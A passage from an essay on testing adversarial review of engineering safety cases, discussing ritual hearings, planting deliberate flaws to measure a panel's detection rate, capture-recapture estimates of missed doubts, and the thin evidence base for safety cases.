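The Nimrod team closed H73 by relabelling it. A manufacturer can do something similar with a carefully chosen sentence. Haddon-Cave repeats Tim Kelly's warning about diagrams that contain the statement "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a hazard log. The situation recorded in the log may be less simple, but a busy reader probably won't open it.

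Rewording is sometimes the right response to a challenge. When the pump's manufacturer withdrew "never" and claimed a failure rate of at most 0.75%, it weakened its claim and gave the regulator new information. A reviewer can check whether the product, the evidence, or the strength of the claim has changed. If none of them has, the rewording has left the doubt open.

Readers can't make this check themselves when a company answers an objection in private or redacts the evidence.

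### In defence of ritual

Ritual challenge has some uses even when it doesn't test the claim. A public hearing shows people that somebody has listened to them, which may make them more willing to accept a decision they dislike. The minutes preserve objections that would otherwise be lost. Safety case authors may also prepare better if they know a panel will question them.

Trust is valuable only if the system deserves it. If a hearing with a detection rate of 5% persuades patients to rely on a dangerous pump, they would have been better off staying suspicious. The hearing's record is easier to defend as a benefit, because it helps later investigators even if the hearing achieved nothing else, provided it gives the objections in the critic's own words.

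Preparing for a challenge could make safety cases sounder even if the challenge itself finds few flaws. Suppose 80% of cases are sound at first, and authors who expect a challenge find and fix half of their fatal flaws beforehand. The share of sound cases then rises to 90%. Even if the panel detects only 5% of the remaining flawed cases, a case that passes has a 90% chance of being sound. That is almost as good as the 93% chance when authors do not prepare but the panel is serious.

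But authors have little reason to keep preparing for a panel that never finds anything. New employees may fear it, but their colleagues will soon tell them that everybody passes. The panel works as a deterrent only if authors overestimate how often it finds problems, as the public does, and authors have far more opportunity than the public to learn the actual rate.

People who expect to be questioned may also prepare the wrong thing. BAE Systems knew that its customer and an independent adviser would attend the handover meetings, but it arrived with 40% of the hazards still open. If anything, expecting questions encouraged it to manage how it presented the work.

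The best evidence for a deterrent effect comes from psychology. In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people knew they would have to justify their judgements. People thought more carefully and self-critically when they didn't know their audience's views, but tended to move towards those views when they knew them. This favours challengers whose views the developer can't predict over ones it knows well. But these were laboratory judgements, and nobody seems to have measured whether engineers who expect a challenge write safety cases with fewer fatal flaws.

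A company could test fairly cheaply whether early notice of a challenge affects the number of flaws in a safety case. It could tell half of its teams at the start of a project that a hostile panel will examine their safety case, and tell the other half shortly before the session. Reviewers who don't know when each team was told would then count the flaws in the drafts. The company would need many teams, because fatal flaws are rare.

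### Planting flaws

To estimate a panel's detection rate, somebody has to know about flaws that the panel doesn't. The most direct method is to plant flaws in copies of a sound-looking safety case and count how many the panel finds. Software engineers have long done the same with programs, adding bugs to estimate how good their testing is.

Estimating a panel's detection rate precisely requires many planted flaws. A panel that finds 14 out of 20 has an estimated detection rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. Exposing a challenge that is only a ritual takes fewer planted flaws. If a panel misses all ten planted flaws, the organiser can be 95% confident that its detection rate is below about 26%.

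The planted flaws also have to resemble real ones. Wrong numbers in a table are easy to plant and find, but a panel could catch all of them and still overlook a missing hazard, such as the insulin pump's ninth, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. The organiser should therefore report separate detection rates for calculation errors, weak inferences, false assumptions and omissions.

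Past accidents are a good source of realistic flaws. An organiser could disguise the reasoning about H73, mix it with 19 sound hazard assessments, and ask reviewers which they would reject. If only half the reviewers had Yuan and Kelly's list of questions, the exercise would also test those questions without the benefit of hindsight.

Panels behave differently when they know they are being tested, so the organiser should sometimes plant a flaw in their ordinary work without warning. A planted flaw that nobody finds could end up in the approved document, so someone outside the panel must keep a list of these flaws and remove them before anyone makes a decision.

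### Comparing independent teams

Organisers can also estimate the number of missed doubts without planting anything, by applying a method called capture-recapture to lists of doubts. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, tag and release them, and see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two teams examine the pump's safety case separately. One finds 12 doubts and the other finds nine, and six are on both lists. The first team has found six of the second team's nine, or two thirds. If it has also found two thirds of all the doubts there are, the total is 18:

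12 × 9 / 6 = 18

Together the teams have listed 15 different doubts (12 + 9 − 6), so about three remain unseen.

The estimate is fragile because the numbers are so small. If only five doubts had been on both lists, the estimated total would have been about 22, with 16 found and nearly six unseen. A single disagreement about whether two doubts are the same can therefore almost double the estimated number of unseen doubts.

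Shared blind spots cause a more serious error. Suppose the safety case has 30 doubts. Engineers can see 18 of them, and the other 12 are obvious only to someone who has worked on a hospital ward. If both teams are all engineers, neither will find any of those 12. The overlap between their lists carries no information about them, so the formula still gives a total of 18. The true number of unseen doubts is 15, five times the estimated 3.

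The same thing happens in a milder form when some doubts are easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, so the overlap is large and the estimated total is too low. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, unless the teams have divided the work. If one reads the software and the other examines the pump's mechanics, they will find few of the same doubts and the formula will give too high a total.

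Planting flaws in a safety case can reveal whether two teams tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each team finds 10 of 20 planted flaws. If the teams miss flaws independently, about five should escape both. If nine escape both, the teams think too much alike, and the organiser should replace one of them with people from another profession.

Even a correct total doesn't show how much the unseen doubts matter. Missing three doubts about the manual's wording is harmless, but missing one about overdoses could kill somebody.

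Since the 1990s, software engineers have used capture-recapture to judge inspections of designs and code. Nobody appears to have published a detection rate, based on either this method or planted flaws, for an organised attack on a complete safety case. The published lists of doubts about the Large Hadron Collider and DeepMind's model can't provide one, because in both projects the second group had seen the first group's work.

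### Waiting to see who was right

A company can also record every doubt and check later which ones proved right. If a panel identified 14 real flaws before approval and six more were found in service, the panel caught at most 70% of the flaws, because others may remain undiscovered.

Finding out whether an objection was right can take a long time. Objectors at Windscale doubted that Britain would need the recovered plutonium for a new generation of reactors. Britain never built those reactors commercially, but that took decades to become clear. When accidents are rare, a company will learn more from near misses, repair records and complaints than from disasters.

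When a doubt leads to a design change, use in service can also never prove the doubt right. If the manufacturer adds a cut-off device because a critic feared an overdose, nobody will learn whether the original pump would have caused one. A company that counts only accidents would give the critic no credit, so it should test the old design on a bench when it can and record the result next to the critic's name.

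### How little anyone knows about safety cases

The missing detection rates are part of a wider lack of evidence about safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on the method at York, describe the evidence for its value as poor. They call published accounts of large projects "little more than detailed anecdotes". The main study of whether assurance cases are effective relied on a literature review and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience.

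Habli and colleagues say safety cases lack good evidence because companies rarely publish them or share data, there is little money for this research, and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Most other safety activities lack good evidence too. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) complain that practitioners use neither theory nor evidence to decide what to do.

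Habli and colleagues point out that a safety case almost certainly has some effect. At the least, it costs money that a company could have spent on other safety work, and it gives engineers the impression that they have done something valuable. Researchers should therefore compare rival explanations of what safety cases do, including unflattering ones, instead of asking whether they have any effect.

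Adversarial review may raise confidence because challengers find flaws that the authors then fix, or mainly because the session makes people feel better about a decision they have already taken. Both explanations predict satisfied participants and many closed objections, so surveys and audits of the paperwork can't tell them apart. Deliberately planting flaws in the safety case can help distinguish them, because only the first explanation predicts that the panel will find the flaws.

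A test that uses doctored arguments avoids the largest expense that Habli and colleagues describe, which is developing a system twice. If four reviewers each spent two days on each of ten doctored arguments, they would use 80 working days, fewer than the 91.9 it took to build the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system.
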